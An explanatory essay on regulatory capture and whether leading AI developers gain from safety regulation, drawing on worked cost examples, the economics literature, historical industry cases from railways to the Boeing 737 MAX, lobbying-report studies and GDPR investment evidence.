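
Suppose that a safety rule costs every company in a market $50 million a year, regardless of size. The leader sells 100 million units a year and the entrant sells 5 million. After the rule takes effect, the price rises by $2 and both companies sell as much as before:

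| | Leader | Entrant |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance cost | $50 million | $50 million |
| Compliance cost per unit | $0.50 | $10 |
| Extra revenue at $2 a unit | $200 million | $10 million |
| Change in yearly profit | +$150 million | −$40 million |

Any price rise between $0.50 and $10 would help the leader and hurt the entrant. Customers pay $210 million more, of which $100 million covers compliance and $110 million adds to the two companies' combined profit.

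The leader's gain comes entirely from the higher price. If the price stayed the same, both companies would lose $50 million, and the leader would have no obvious reason to want the rule unless it expected the entrant to give up.

The price may not rise, because the compliance cost here is fixed. Hviid and Olczak note in *Raising rivals fixed costs* that the traditional theory is about variable costs, which grow with each unit sold. A company that must pay $50 million however much it sells has no new reason to charge more. The price is likely to rise only if the rule drives some companies out of the market or discourages others from entering.

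The entrant in the example probably would leave. If units sell for $20 and cost $15 to make, it earned $25 million a year before the rule. Even with $2 more per unit, it would now lose $15 million. Once it closes, customers have 100 million units to buy instead of 105 million, and the price rises until they want no more than that. How far it rises depends on how easily customers can do without the product:

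| Fall in demand when the price rises by 1% | Rise in price | Change in leader's yearly profit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | $1.90 | +$140 million |
| 1% | $0.95 | +$45 million |
| 2% | $0.48 | −$2 million |

So the $2 in the example depends on customers being fairly insensitive to price. If they have good alternatives, such as an open-weight model that the rule doesn't cover, the leader may gain nothing from the entrant's departure.

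### If the rule exempts the entrant

Many rules apply only above a threshold, such as a certain level of revenue. Suppose that the entrant falls below it and pays nothing:

| Case | Leader | Entrant |
|---|---|---|
| Both pay, price rises by $2 | +$150 million | −$40 million |
| Both pay, price unchanged | −$50 million | −$50 million |
| Entrant exempt, price rises by $2 | +$150 million | +$10 million |
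| Entrant exempt, price unchanged | −$50 million | $0 |

The exemption makes the outcome in the last row much more likely than the one in the third. The entrant has no reason to leave, and if the leader raised its price, the entrant could expand and take some of the leader's customers. The leader would lose $5 of profit on each lost sale, or $50 million for every 10 million units. With the exemption, the rule burdens the leader and modestly helps the entrant.

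This kind of exemption often has political support. Stigler observed that small companies tend to get more from regulation than their size would suggest. Under the oil quotas, the smallest refineries could import 11.4% of the oil they used each day, and the largest only 3.8%.

But an exemption can discourage small companies from growing. If the threshold is 10 million units, an entrant selling just under that number earns about $50 million. If it sells slightly more, compliance costs wipe out that profit, and it must sell 20 million units to earn $50 million again. A company that can grow quickly will pass through this range, but a slower one may prefer to stay small. The leader would then face many small competitors and few medium-sized ones.

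The exemption does not help a competitor as large as the leader. If two companies each sell 100 million units, the rule costs both $0.50 a unit, so neither gains an advantage.

### Whether both objections can be true

The example also shows how a rule could damage the economy while enriching the leader. When the entrant closes, total output falls from 105 million units to 100 million, about 5%. If the price rises by $2, the leader's profit still grows from $500 million to $650 million. Workers at the entrant lose their jobs and customers buy fewer units at a higher price, while the leader's shareholders gain.

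The leader could even sell less than before and still make more profit. The price rise increases its earnings from $5 to $7 a unit, and it pays $50 million for compliance, so its profit stays above the original $500 million as long as it sells at least 79 million units. With the entrant gone, total output could fall by a quarter before the leader was worse off.

If the rule cut the leader's sales to 50 million units, its profit would drop to $300 million, and it would make no sense to claim that the leader had designed the rule to increase its profits. Similarly, a critic who predicts that a slowdown would destroy the leading AI developers cannot also say that it would make them richer.

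The critic could mean different companies, though. Chipmakers and construction firms might lose while AI developers gained. Similarly, on the Monday after Amodei's first essay, Nvidia's shares fell, but shares in several companies that buy its chips rose.

Developers might also profit from a slowdown that harmed no competitor. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a situation in which each company has reason to keep racing while the others do. Suppose two developers each have $15 billion in annual revenue and spend $10 billion of it on training, mostly to keep up with each other. A rule that cut both training budgets to $6 billion would raise each company's profit from $5 billion to $9 billion and cost their suppliers $8 billion in orders. Neither company could safely make the cut alone, because its customers might move to the other.

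That result depends on customers continuing to pay as much for models that improve more slowly, and on nobody else catching up. If the rule slows only the leading companies, smaller developers can narrow the gap, and the leaders may lose more in sales than they save on training.

A selfish company might support a rule that lowers its profits if it expects something worse without the rule. Suppose the leader in the example believes that a serious accident would lead the government to ban its product, which would cost it the whole $500 million. It would gladly accept a rule that cost $50 million and made such a ban much less likely. So a company's support for a rule isn't necessarily altruistic, even if the rule would reduce its profits.

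### Capture that weakens rules

Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article that made the idea famous. Writers have since used the phrase to mean very different things. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) quotes a definition by the economist Ernesto Dal Bó that covers any process by which special interests affect what the state does. Under that definition, a company that persuaded Congress to pass an excellent safety law would have captured Congress.

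Daniel Carpenter and David Moss define regulatory capture more narrowly in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014). Under their definition, capture occurs only when the industry repeatedly turns the rules or their enforcement against the public interest, by its own intent and action.

Their definition covers two opposite results. In entry-barrier capture, which was Stigler's main concern, companies obtain rules that keep competitors out. In corrosive capture, companies get rules repealed, weakened or left unenforced, so that they save money at the public's expense.

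Carpenter and Moss suspect that companies can cooperate more easily on corrosive capture. If the compliance cost in the example fell from $50 million to $10 million and the price stayed the same, the leader and the entrant would each save $40 million, so both would lobby for the cut. They would disagree about a barrier to entry, because it would help the leader and hurt the entrant. In *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, the book's conclusion, Moss and Carpenter judge that pressure to reduce regulation is now probably much more common than pressure to extend it, partly because so many modern rules concern health, safety and the environment.

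Companies can use the same methods for either purpose. They can contribute to campaigns, hire former officials, or threaten regulators with lawsuits. They can also persuade officials to see the world as the industry does. James Kwak, a contributor to Carpenter and Moss's book, calls this cultural capture. The officials may then sincerely believe they are serving the public.

*Law Proofing the Future* cites the philosopher Thomas Metcalf's reasons for thinking AI regulation is especially prone to capture: the technology changes quickly, companies know much more about it than regulators do, and a few companies hold most of the resources. These conditions could help companies get useless rules passed or useful ones blocked. Outside groups may also try to influence an AI regulator. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists lawyers, media companies,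 universities and the healthcare industry among those whose incomes AI could threaten. These groups might want strict rules on AI for reasons that have little to do with safety.

### How much capture a rule can survive

Moss and Carpenter use a simple formula to show when a captured rule is still worth keeping:

net benefit = benefits of the rule − its costs − the loss caused by capture

Capture is weak if the rule's net benefit to the public remains positive, and strong if the loss from capture makes it negative. When capture is strong, the government should repeal the rule or start again. (Their version also allows for a minimum net benefit above zero.) They think weak capture is common and strong capture is rare.

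Suppose the rule in the worked example halves a 1% yearly chance of a disaster that would cost $100 billion. That prevents $500 million of expected damage a year. Compliance costs $100 million, so the net benefit is $400 million. The leader's extra profit comes from customers, which may be unfair, but it is a transfer and does not reduce the net benefit.

Now suppose that exempting the entrant would save $50 million in compliance costs and allow only $20 million of expected damage, because the entrant's product is less dangerous. The exemption would raise the rule's net benefit by $30 million, to $430 million. If the exemption is missing because of the leader's lobbying, capture costs the public that $30 million each year. This is weak capture, and the remedy is to add the exemption and keep the rule.

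The answer changes if the entrant's product is as dangerous as the leader's. If the exemption caused $200 million of expected damage, its net benefit would fall to $250 million, and the government would be right to refuse it. The leader would still profit from the refusal, but this would not be regulatory capture, because the rule would be the one that best served the public. Whether to exempt small AI developers therefore depends on how dangerous their models are.

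### Proving capture

Carpenter and Moss ask anyone who alleges capture to show three things:

1. **An account of the public interest.** The accuser says what a good rule would look like and gives reasons that others could test and reject.
2. **A shift away from it.** The actual rule, or its enforcement, moved from that standard towards what the industry wanted.
3. **Intent and action by the industry.** Companies deliberately worked for the shift, effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

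Investigating the missing exemption would require evidence of how dangerous small companies' products are, a draft or earlier proposal that exempted those companies, and records of the leading company lobbying against the exemption. It would also help to know whether lawmakers had other reasons to drop it, such as a belief that a uniform rule would be easier to enforce.

Researchers have often accepted much weaker evidence of regulatory capture. In 1892 the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway president to keep the new federal railway commission, predicting that it would come to take the railways' view. Scholars have quoted his letter ever since as evidence of capture, but Carpenter and Moss observe that it records only what one person with a stake in the outcome expected.

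Stigler proposed inferring a rule's purpose from its effects. But almost every rule makes somebody richer, so a researcher who looks for winners will almost always find some, whether or not the rule was meant to help them. Large companies can also do better under regulation because they have more staff and experience, even if nobody designed the rules to favor them.

*Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, a paper from the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin, identifies 27 patterns of corporate capture and reports 249 cases that fit them in 100 articles published around the negotiations over the European Union's AI Act and three international AI summits. This is useful evidence that AI companies try hard to influence policy. To meet Carpenter and Moss's standard, each case would also need evidence that policy changed as a result and that the change harmed the public.

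Companies rarely write down that they intend to harm the public, so Carpenter and Moss admit that their standard will leave some real capture unproved. They accept this because they think people diagnose capture far too readily. A legislator who must vote next week can reasonably act on weaker evidence than a historian would want, particularly if a small change to the bill would remove the suspicious advantage.

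### Whether a selfish supporter can be right

Bruce Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) explains why good causes often have selfish supporters. Yandle reviewed proposed federal regulations for a White House council in the 1970s. He expected companies to welcome his efforts to make the rules cheaper, but some feared he would succeed. The title refers to two groups that supported American laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported the laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers supported them because they could sell illegal alcohol while the bars were closed. Both groups got what they wanted, and the Baptists made the laws respectable.

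Yandle later called his theory "perhaps novel but crude" in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*. The theory predicts which rules will win political support but is little help in judging which rules are good. The bootleggers' profits alone don't show whether Sunday closing reduced drunkenness, because that depends on how people drank. If most drinkers bought from bootleggers instead, the law failed, and the Baptists had reason to reconsider it.

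R Street, a free-market think tank, applies the idea to AI, with safety advocates as the Baptists. The comparison is fair as a description of a coalition, but it doesn't show that the advocates are wrong about the danger, just as the Baptists' sincerity didn't show that they were right about alcohol.

The roles are harder to separate when one company plays both. An AI developer's chief executive can believe that the technology is dangerous and also see that a rule would help the company. Karpf, an outsider, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes serious harm from AI more likely, and he wants regulation that changes companies' incentives, but he thinks Amodei should not be the one to decide how fast the industry goes.

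A company's motive matters when the only support for a claim is the company's word. If a developer says that an unreleased model is too dangerous for its competitors to build, and nobody else can examine the model, the developer's commercial interest is a good reason to doubt the claim. There is less reason for doubt if independent evaluators test the model and reach the same conclusion. Companies that call their products safe should face the same skepticism, since they also have money at stake.

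A company's self-interest is more likely to show in the details of a rule than in its general purpose. Two laws could require equally good safety tests, but one might also charge a fee that only the largest developers could afford, or exempt existing models from tests that new ones must pass.

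## Industries whose leading companies supported regulation

People who suspect that AI companies want regulation because it would protect them often point to older industries whose leading companies supported it. The best-known American cases are railways and trucking, cigarettes, toys, chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and aircraft. In each case, large companies got something they wanted from the government, but the effects on the public varied widely. Trucking rules made freight more expensive for over 40 years, while the ozone rules prevented a great deal of skin cancer.

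### Railways

In 1887 Congress created the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC), the first major federal regulatory agency, to regulate railways. Kolko (2015), in *Railroads and Regulations, 1877-1916*, a book first published in 1965, argued that the railways welcomed regulation because it promised the stable rates and profits that they could not secure by themselves (as summarised by Harbeson, 1967, in *Railroads and Regulation, 1877–1916*). Historians had long believed that farmers and other shippers demanded the ICC as protection from railway monopolies, and that the railways bitterly resisted it.

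Competing railways had tried forming pools, in which they agreed how to divide the traffic, but the agreements kept breaking down. Albert Fink, who ran the pools, hoped that Congress would make the agreements enforceable in court. The 1887 Act banned pools instead, which is some evidence against Kolko's thesis.

Robert Bradley and Roger Donway, writing for Econlib, also accuse Kolko of distorting his evidence. Kolko quoted Fink as telling Congress that the "first step" should be to legalise pooling. In the full testimony, Fink was describing what Congress should do if voluntary efforts failed, and he added that it would be better for the government not to interfere yet, "and perhaps not at any time". Bradley and Donway think railway leaders often offered concessions because they feared something worse. Charles Francis Adams Jr., president of the Union Pacific, first recommended a commission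 that could only investigate and publish its findings. He accepted a stronger one after senators made clear that this was not enough. Bradley runs a free-market energy institute, but anyone can check the quotations against the hearings. The railway historian Maury Klein, quoted on the free-market blog MasterResource, concluded that Kolko's version of capture had been "pretty thoroughly demolished".

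Even so, many railways gained from the Act. In *The Economic Incidence of the Interstate Commerce Act of 1887* (1987), Gilligan, Marshall and Weingast trace the gain to a clause that stopped a railway from charging more for a short trip than for a longer one over the same line in the same direction. Small towns often had only one railway and paid high rates, while several railways competed for freight between big cities. After the Act, short-haul rates fell and long-haul rates rose.

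The clause made price wars less attractive. Suppose a railway carries 100 loads between two cities, where it has competitors, and 50 loads from a small town on the way, where it has none. It charges $20 a load for both. If it cut the long-haul price to $18 and won 20 more loads, its long-haul revenue would rise from $2,000 to $2,160. If each extra load cost $5 to carry, its profit would rise by $60. Under the clause, however, it would also have to cut the small town's price to $18 and lose $100 in revenue there, so its total profit would fall by $40. Railways could therefore compete less fiercely without any secret agreement.

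Gilligan and colleagues tested this with share prices. They looked at October and November 1886, when the Supreme Court struck down state regulation of interstate railways and made a federal law much more likely, and at the spring of 1887, when the ICC began to interpret the clause. Over the two periods combined, railway shares rose by an average of about 6% more than the market and the economy would explain. Shares in coal companies, which shipped a lot of freight over short distances, rose by nearly 16%. These estimates are imprecise because the share data are monthly and cover only five years. The gains were larger for railways that had been earning high returns on short routes where shippers had no alternative. If the Act had rescued failing cartels, the railways with the weakest cartels should have gained most. The Act seems to have been a compromise that helped some railways and some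 of their customers, while long-haul shippers paid more.

### Trucking

Regulation of trucks is a much clearer case of protection. By the 1930s, trucks were taking freight from the railways, and the railways lobbied persistently for the ICC to regulate them, according to *Trucking Deregulation* by Moore, an economist who had served on President Reagan's Council of Economic Advisers. State regulators and the ICC also wanted this. According to the Cato Institute, the truckers' trade association changed its stance on federal legislation after the Supreme Court struck down a New Deal law that had let the industry restrict competition.

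The Motor Carrier Act of 1935 required every interstate trucking company to hold a licence. Companies already in business had a right to one if they could document their past service, but the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC) granted fewer than a third of about 89,000 such applications. New companies had to show that the public needed them. If a licensed trucker said it was willing to carry the goods, the ICC rejected the newcomer, even if nobody was offering the service. In 1948 Congress overrode President Truman's veto and exempted truckers from antitrust law so that they could set rates together.

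The only practical way into many markets was to buy an existing licence. By the 1970s, the right to carry certain goods on certain routes sold for hundreds of thousands of dollars. The price is a rough measure of what the protection was worth. A buyer who pays $300,000 for a licence and could earn 10% elsewhere must expect the licence to bring in an extra $30,000 a year.

Kamerschen and Paul (1978), in *The Value of Operating Rights in Regulated Trucking*, disputed that these prices proved monopoly. A licence might also be valuable because loyal customers came with it, or because buying one saved the expense of applying. But when Congress made licences easy to get in 1980, their price fell almost to zero, which counts against the customer explanation because loyal customers would have been as valuable as before. The saved expense fits the fall better, but applying had been expensive partly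 because existing truckers could easily contest a newcomer's application.

Moore gives these figures for the industry before and after the reform:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Licensed trucking companies | fewer than 20,000 in 1980 | more than 40,000 in 1990 |
| Price of a licence | up to hundreds of thousands of dollars | close to zero |
| Rates for full truckloads, after inflation | 1977 level | about 25% lower by 1982 |
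| Union members as a share of workers | around 60% in the late 1970s | 28% in 1985 |

The recession of the early 1980s must have caused some of the fall in rates. But comparisons from before the reform also suggest that regulation raised rates. Goods that the law exempted from regulation cost 20 to 40% less to ship than the same goods under ICC control, and cooked poultry, which the ICC regulated, cost nearly 50% more to ship than fresh poultry, which it did not regulate.

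Licensed trucking companies and their drivers had shared the gains from regulation. Regulated companies paid union workers about 50% more than comparable workers earned in other industries, and both the trucking companies' association and the Teamsters union fought the 1980 reform. The railways had done much to bring the system about but gained less from it, and they kept losing freight to trucks for decades.

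Many officials in the Depression sincerely believed that excessive competition was ruining transport companies and making the roads dangerous. That belief explains why Congress passed the law in 1935 better than it explains why the law lasted 45 years. In the *Motor Carrier Act of 1980*, Congress found that the old rules had tended in some circumstances "to inhibit market entry".

### Tobacco

Philip Morris, the maker of Marlboro, spent years supporting a law to let the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulate tobacco. It had about 51% of the American cigarette market in the late 2000s, compared with about 28% for its nearest competitor, Reynolds American, according to Investor's Business Daily. Congress passed the law in June 2009 by 307 votes to 97 in the House and 79 to 17 in the Senate (The Washington Times, 2009).

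Philip Morris said it wanted national manufacturing standards and action against counterfeit cigarettes (Convenience Store News' *Philip Morris Affirms Support of FDA Measures*). An executive of its parent company, Altria, said supporting the law would strengthen its reputation as the most responsible manufacturer.

Marlboro's competitors opposed the legislation. R.J. Reynolds called it "the most anti-competitive bill passed by Congress in decades" (Convenience Store News' *Where There's Smoke, There's Ire*), and critics nicknamed it the Marlboro Monopoly Act, according to ProMarket. The competitors' main argument, reported in CSP Daily News' *Obama Bound*, was that when fewer people smoke each year, a cigarette company can grow only by winning smokers from other brands, and limits on marketing make that harder. The law also required FDA authorisation for new tobacco products, while products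 on sale by February 2007 could stay on the market without it. The marketing limits and the authorisation rule both favoured the brand that already had the most customers.

The FDA charges tobacco manufacturers fees according to their market share, so Philip Morris pays far more than anyone else. Those fees don't fall more heavily on small companies, but laboratory tests and applications do, because they cost a small company much more per cigarette.

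Philip Morris's market share fell from about half in 2009 to about 47% in 2023. Reynolds bought Lorillard, the third-largest company, in 2015, and Liggett, which sells discount cigarettes, roughly doubled its small share. Philip Morris may still have benefited from the law, since it might have lost more customers without it. Between 2009 and 2023, the number of cigarettes it sold fell by about half, while its yearly profit from them roughly doubled before adjusting for inflation. It did this by raising prices, which is easier in a market with few competitors and addicted customers, whether or not the FDA regulates it.

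About 21% of American adults smoked in 2009 and about 11% in 2023. The law can't account for the whole fall. Smoking had been declining for decades, the federal tax on a pack had risen by 62 cents two months before Congress passed the law, and many smokers later switched to e-cigarettes. Lawsuits by tobacco companies also delayed the large picture warnings the law required, and Congress left menthol out of its ban on flavoured cigarettes.

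Health organisations had campaigned for FDA regulation for years, so Philip Morris's support alone does not explain why the law passed. Some public-health researchers opposed the compromise because they feared the company would use its "FDA regulated" status to look respectable and defend itself in court. Others thought stronger control of cigarettes was worth that risk. They could be right even if the law also made it harder for Reynolds to compete with Marlboro.

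### Toys

Toy companies recalled millions of toys in 2007, many because of lead paint. Mattel, the largest American toymaker, issued several of the recalls. Congress responded in August 2008 with a law that set strict limits on lead and on phthalates, chemicals that soften plastic. The law also required companies to have independent laboratories test samples of products for children aged 12 and under.

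A laboratory charges about the same to test a toy whether the company makes 100 copies or 100,000. If the tests cost $500, they add $5 to the cost of each toy in a batch of 100 but half a cent in a batch of 100,000. A workshop that makes 30 different wooden toys would have to pay for 30 sets of tests.

Reason's *Plastic Politics* reports that Mattel spent $1 million lobbying for a provision that let companies test toys in their own laboratories if these were "firewalled", meaning that managers elsewhere in the company could not influence the results. The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), which enforces the law, approved Mattel's laboratories in August 2009, just as smaller companies had to start paying outside ones. It did so "quietly", according to Claims Journal (2009). The Handmade Toy Alliance (2009), a group of small producers, pointed out that Mattel had recalled 12.7 million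 toys since 2007.

When the CPSC unanimously approved two more of Mattel's laboratories in 2010, it said the company had shown that they would protect consumers at least as well as an outside laboratory, according to the San Mateo Daily Journal. Other manufacturers could apply on the same terms, but a family workshop could never afford a laboratory. In one vote that year, the CPSC recognised four firewalled laboratories. By then it had recognised nearly 250 independent ones.

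In August 2011, three years after the original law, Congress let businesses with no more than $1 million in yearly revenue skip many of the outside tests for products they made in quantities of up to 7,500 a year. These businesses still had to meet the same safety limits and pay for some of the most important tests, including those for lead in paint. The House passed the change by 421 votes to 2.

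That vote suggests that Congress had overlooked small toymakers in its hurry, and that no powerful company was determined to keep the burden on them. Parents and consumer groups had demanded the law, largely because of Mattel's failures. Mattel clearly lobbied for the provision on laboratories and saved money from it. To show capture in Carpenter and Moss's sense, critics would also need evidence that Mattel's laboratories missed dangers that independent ones would have found. Mattel had an advantage partly because it was involved while Congress wrote the law, whereas Reason notes that most small toymakers did not know the law was coming until it was too late.

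### Ozone-depleting chemicals

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were once common in refrigerators, air conditioners and spray cans. They destroy ozone in the upper atmosphere, where it blocks the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. DuPont, the largest producer, spent years asking governments to wait. In a 1986 statement, it said it had expected any damage to the ozone layer to be gradual, which would leave time to settle the science before adding more rules.

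DuPont came out in favour of international limits later that year, and in 1987 governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to halve production of the main CFCs. The company was still not calling for a ban. In a letter quoted in Greenpeace's *Du Pont*, it told senators in early March 1988 that the evidence did "not point to the need for dramatic CFC emission reductions". Within three weeks, after scientists had published a new review of the ozone data, it promised to stop making CFCs.

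DuPont had commercial reasons to change its position. Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, argue that CFCs were becoming less profitable, and that international rules offered DuPont and a few other producers a new and more profitable market in substitutes. Customers had no reason to pay more for a substitute while CFCs were legal. Suppose CFCs sell for $1 a kilogram at a profit of 5 cents, while a substitute sells for $4 at a profit of 80 cents. A producer that sells 100,000 kilograms of CFCs makes a profit of $5,000. If a ban forces its customers to switch and they buy only 10,000 kilograms of the substitute, it makes $8,000.

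A treaty also suited DuPont better than an American law would have. The United States had already banned most CFC sprays in 1978, and under a stricter national law, foreign producers could still have sold CFCs elsewhere.

Money was only part of the explanation. Maxwell and Briscoe also give weight to the discovery of the ozone hole over Antarctica and the threat of new American rules. Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, accepts that governments pushed industry towards new technology, but shows that companies' choices of technology also shaped the rules.

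The public benefited, whatever DuPont's motives were. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated at the time that the treaty would prevent about $3.6 trillion in harm to Americans, mostly deaths from skin cancer, at a cost of about $21 billion. Scientists now expect the ozone layer to recover over most of the world by about 2040.

DuPont's interests affected which chemicals replaced CFCs. Greenpeace accused the industry of positioning itself to control the market for two families of substitutes, HCFCs and HFCs. HCFCs still destroy some ozone, and HFCs are powerful greenhouse gases. Governments later agreed to phase out HCFCs and to cut HFCs sharply. The objection to DuPont's influence was therefore much stronger for the choice of substitutes than for the decision to restrict CFCs.

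### Aircraft certification

Boeing and other aircraft manufacturers lobbied to do more of the government's safety checks themselves because it saved time. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify that a new aircraft is safe before airlines can fly it, but it has long let manufacturers' employees do some of this work on its behalf. The manufacturers pay these employees, who are supposed to represent the FAA. Congress expanded this delegation in early October 2018.

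Later that month a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia, and another crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people. The FAA had approved the aircraft in March 2017, when Boeing was competing hard with a new Airbus model. On both flights, a faulty sensor triggered software that repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down. Boeing had designed the software to rely on one sensor at a time, and had persuaded the FAA to let it leave the software out of the pilots' manual.

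Democratic staff of a House committee investigated the Boeing 737 MAX for 18 months. Their final report, *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), blamed Boeing's mistaken engineering assumptions, its managers' lack of openness and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". Krisher (2020) reported in *Panel blasts Boeing, FAA for 'horrific culmination' of failures* that the staff doubted whether either Boeing or the regulators had recognised what went wrong.

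This was close to what Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture, because the industry had sought lighter supervision. Delegation helped every manufacturer that could use it, and passengers bore the risk.

An expert committee set up by the transportation secretary after the crashes disagreed, warning that radical changes could damage a system that had achieved a "remarkable level of safety", according to FreightWaves' *Experts’ review defends FAA certification process that approved 737 MAX*. American airlines had an excellent safety record in the decade before the crashes, and the FAA could not easily hire enough engineers to replace the manufacturers' own. In January 2021, Boeing agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge that two of its pilots had misled the FAA about the software. A regulator with more staff and independence might have been harder to mislead, but it would still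 have depended on Boeing for much of its information.

Weak oversight also hurt Boeing. The 737 MAX crashes cost it more than $20 billion, far more than it could have saved by hurrying certification. In December 2020 Congress gave the FAA more control over the manufacturers' employees who act on its behalf and required manufacturers to disclose more about critical systems. AI regulation could face the same problem, since the White House accord of September 2026 relies partly on companies to monitor their own models.

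### How often large companies support regulation

These cases cannot show how often leading companies support regulation. Writers on regulatory capture cite them because the leading companies got what they wanted, and such writers have less reason to mention the many rules that leading companies opposed. American carmakers, for example, resisted airbags for years, and in 1983 the Supreme Court called their resistance "the regulatory equivalent of war".

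Researchers have tried to avoid this bias by collecting large numbers of lobbying reports, which American companies must file by law. For *Lobbying for Regulations*, Macedoni and Weinberger (2024) read about 3,000 of them and used the results to train software to classify the rest. *Measuring Interest Group Positions on Legislation* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) used AI to identify the positions that more than 12,000 interest groups, including companies, unions and campaigners, took on bills in Congress between 2009 and 2022.

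| Source of the count | Subject | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Macedoni and Weinberger, read by people | Stricter regulation | 1,434 | 387 |
| Macedoni and Weinberger, classified by software | Stricter regulation | 33,203 | 1,086 |
| Kim and colleagues | Bills of all kinds | 79,303 | 11,162 |

Lobbying reports do not establish that companies nearly always support regulation, because most state no position, and a company may prefer to advertise its support and keep quiet about its opposition. The software may also have missed some opposition, since it found 97% support where human readers had found 79%, though some of that difference may reflect the topics people chose to read. Kim and colleagues' figures include tax cuts and spending bills, which companies have reasons to like. Another 189,000 positions in their data consisted of seeking amendments or just monitoring a bill.

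Macedoni and Weinberger expect large companies to support rules with high fixed costs, but not rules that raise every company's cost per unit. In a ProMarket summary of their newer results, they report that a company at the 75th percentile of sales is 12 percentage points more likely to support strict rules than one at the 25th percentile with the same amount of capital. The link between sales and support is strongest in concentrated industries.

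Larger companies were more likely to support regulation in both versions of the paper, but the 12-point estimate may not be reliable. In the 2024 draft, a company with ten times the sales of another was only about 0.3 percentage points more likely to support regulation. That draft did not hold capital constant in its main comparison, and the two versions classified the reports differently.

Kim and colleagues find no clear difference in support between large and small companies. Companies at the 90th percentile of employment are 19.5 percentage points more likely to lobby than those at the 10th, and when they do, a larger share of their activity is simple monitoring. The smaller companies spend a slightly larger share of their effort on opposition, by 1.8 points. Because these results cover bills of every kind, they neither confirm nor refute Macedoni and Weinberger's claim about costly regulation.

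Large companies are much less supportive of rules that restrict their own managers. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Corporate Lobbying Can Undermine Governance Rulemaking* (2025) reports that more than 95% of public companies' letters to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) about corporate governance rules asked for less oversight of managers or more freedom for them, compared with 23% of letters from institutional investors and 8% from individuals. *Comments That Count* (2026) reports that the SEC was more likely to cite companies' letters and change its rules accordingly, and that the cited companies' share prices fell when it did. The fall suggests that managers gained at shareholders' expense.

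Views also differ within an industry or a single debate. Brookings' *Which companies are opposed to the SEC's new climate change disclosure law* examined a sample of 146 major companies and found that the average company mildly supported the rule, but energy companies strongly opposed it. *Breaking Ranks*, a study of oil and gas companies' positions on methane regulation, argues that companies move from opposition to strategic support when outside pressure makes reform look inevitable. A company that endorses a rule at that stage may be trying to shape it, like Adams in 1885, and might still have preferred no rule.

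Macedoni and Weinberger also find that, among companies of similar size, those with heavy debts and expensive equipment that is hard to repurpose tend to oppose stricter rules. If AI companies follow this pattern, data centre owners are likely to resist a slowdown more than developers whose main asset is knowledge. This distinction is becoming less clear as developers sign longer and larger contracts for computing power.

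## Measured effects of regulation on investment, entry and concentration

The history of single industries shows that regulation can protect large companies, but not how strong the effect usually is. Economists can estimate this when they have data on many companies before and after a rule takes effect. In technology, they have studied the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, more closely than any other rule. Researchers found less investment in European start-ups and a larger market share for Google after the GDPR took effect, so it is relevant to both objections.

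### Why the GDPR is a useful test

The GDPR requires companies to have a legal basis, such as consent, for using personal data. Companies must collect no more data than they need and let people see, correct and delete the data held about them. Fines can reach €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide yearly revenue, whichever is larger. The EU enacted the law in April 2016 and began enforcing it on 25 May 2018.

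That fixed date makes it possible to use a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose European start-ups closed 100 investment deals a month before the law and 90 after it, while American start-ups went from 200 to 220. The method assumes that European deals would also have grown by 10% without the law, to 110, so it attributes a loss of 20 deals a month, or 18%, to the law.

The estimate is wrong if something else affected European start-ups at the same time, or if the law also changed the American numbers. The GDPR did affect companies outside Europe, because it applies to anyone who handles EU residents' data. *Privacy Regulation and Firm Performance* (2022) addresses this by comparing industries by how much of their output they sell to Europe. Most researchers have had to use a comparison group that the law partly affected, or no comparison group at all.

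### Venture investment

Jia, Jin and Wagman made the first estimate within six months of enforcement, in *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (2018). They found 17.6% fewer weekly deals in the EU than the American trend implied, and a 39.6% fall in the average amount per deal. They also calculated that young ventures might lose between 3,604 and 29,819 jobs, a range too wide to be of much use. Their data covered only about four months after the law took effect.

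The published version, which used data from January 2014 to April 2019, found that monthly deals fell 26.1%, according to INFORMS's *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021). Deals fell about 31% for ventures that relied heavily on data and 30.3% for ventures up to three years old. Deals for consumer businesses fell after the EU enacted the law, while deals for companies that sell to other businesses fell only once enforcement began. This pattern makes it more likely that the GDPR was the cause, since consumer businesses and data companies were most exposed to it.

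Some of the missing European deals may have moved to the United States, which would make the loss look larger than it was. In the example above, suppose 10 of the 220 American deals would have gone to Europe without the law. American deals would then have grown by only 5%, Europe would have had 105 deals instead of 110, and the true loss would be 14% instead of 18%. Jia, Jin and Wagman raised this possibility, according to MediaPost's *GDPR Has Chilling Effect On EU Tech Funding*. They found a similar fall when they compared Europe with the rest of the world excluding the United States, so diversion to the United States probably isn't the whole explanation.

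Later work narrowed the finding to foreign investors. Jia, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?*, found that deals led by American investors fell by 20.6%. Deals by EU investors fell by 13%, but that estimate was too imprecise to rule out chance. American investors became about 37% more likely to join deals with European partners, which offset part of the loss. They may have wanted a local partner who understood how regulators would apply the law.

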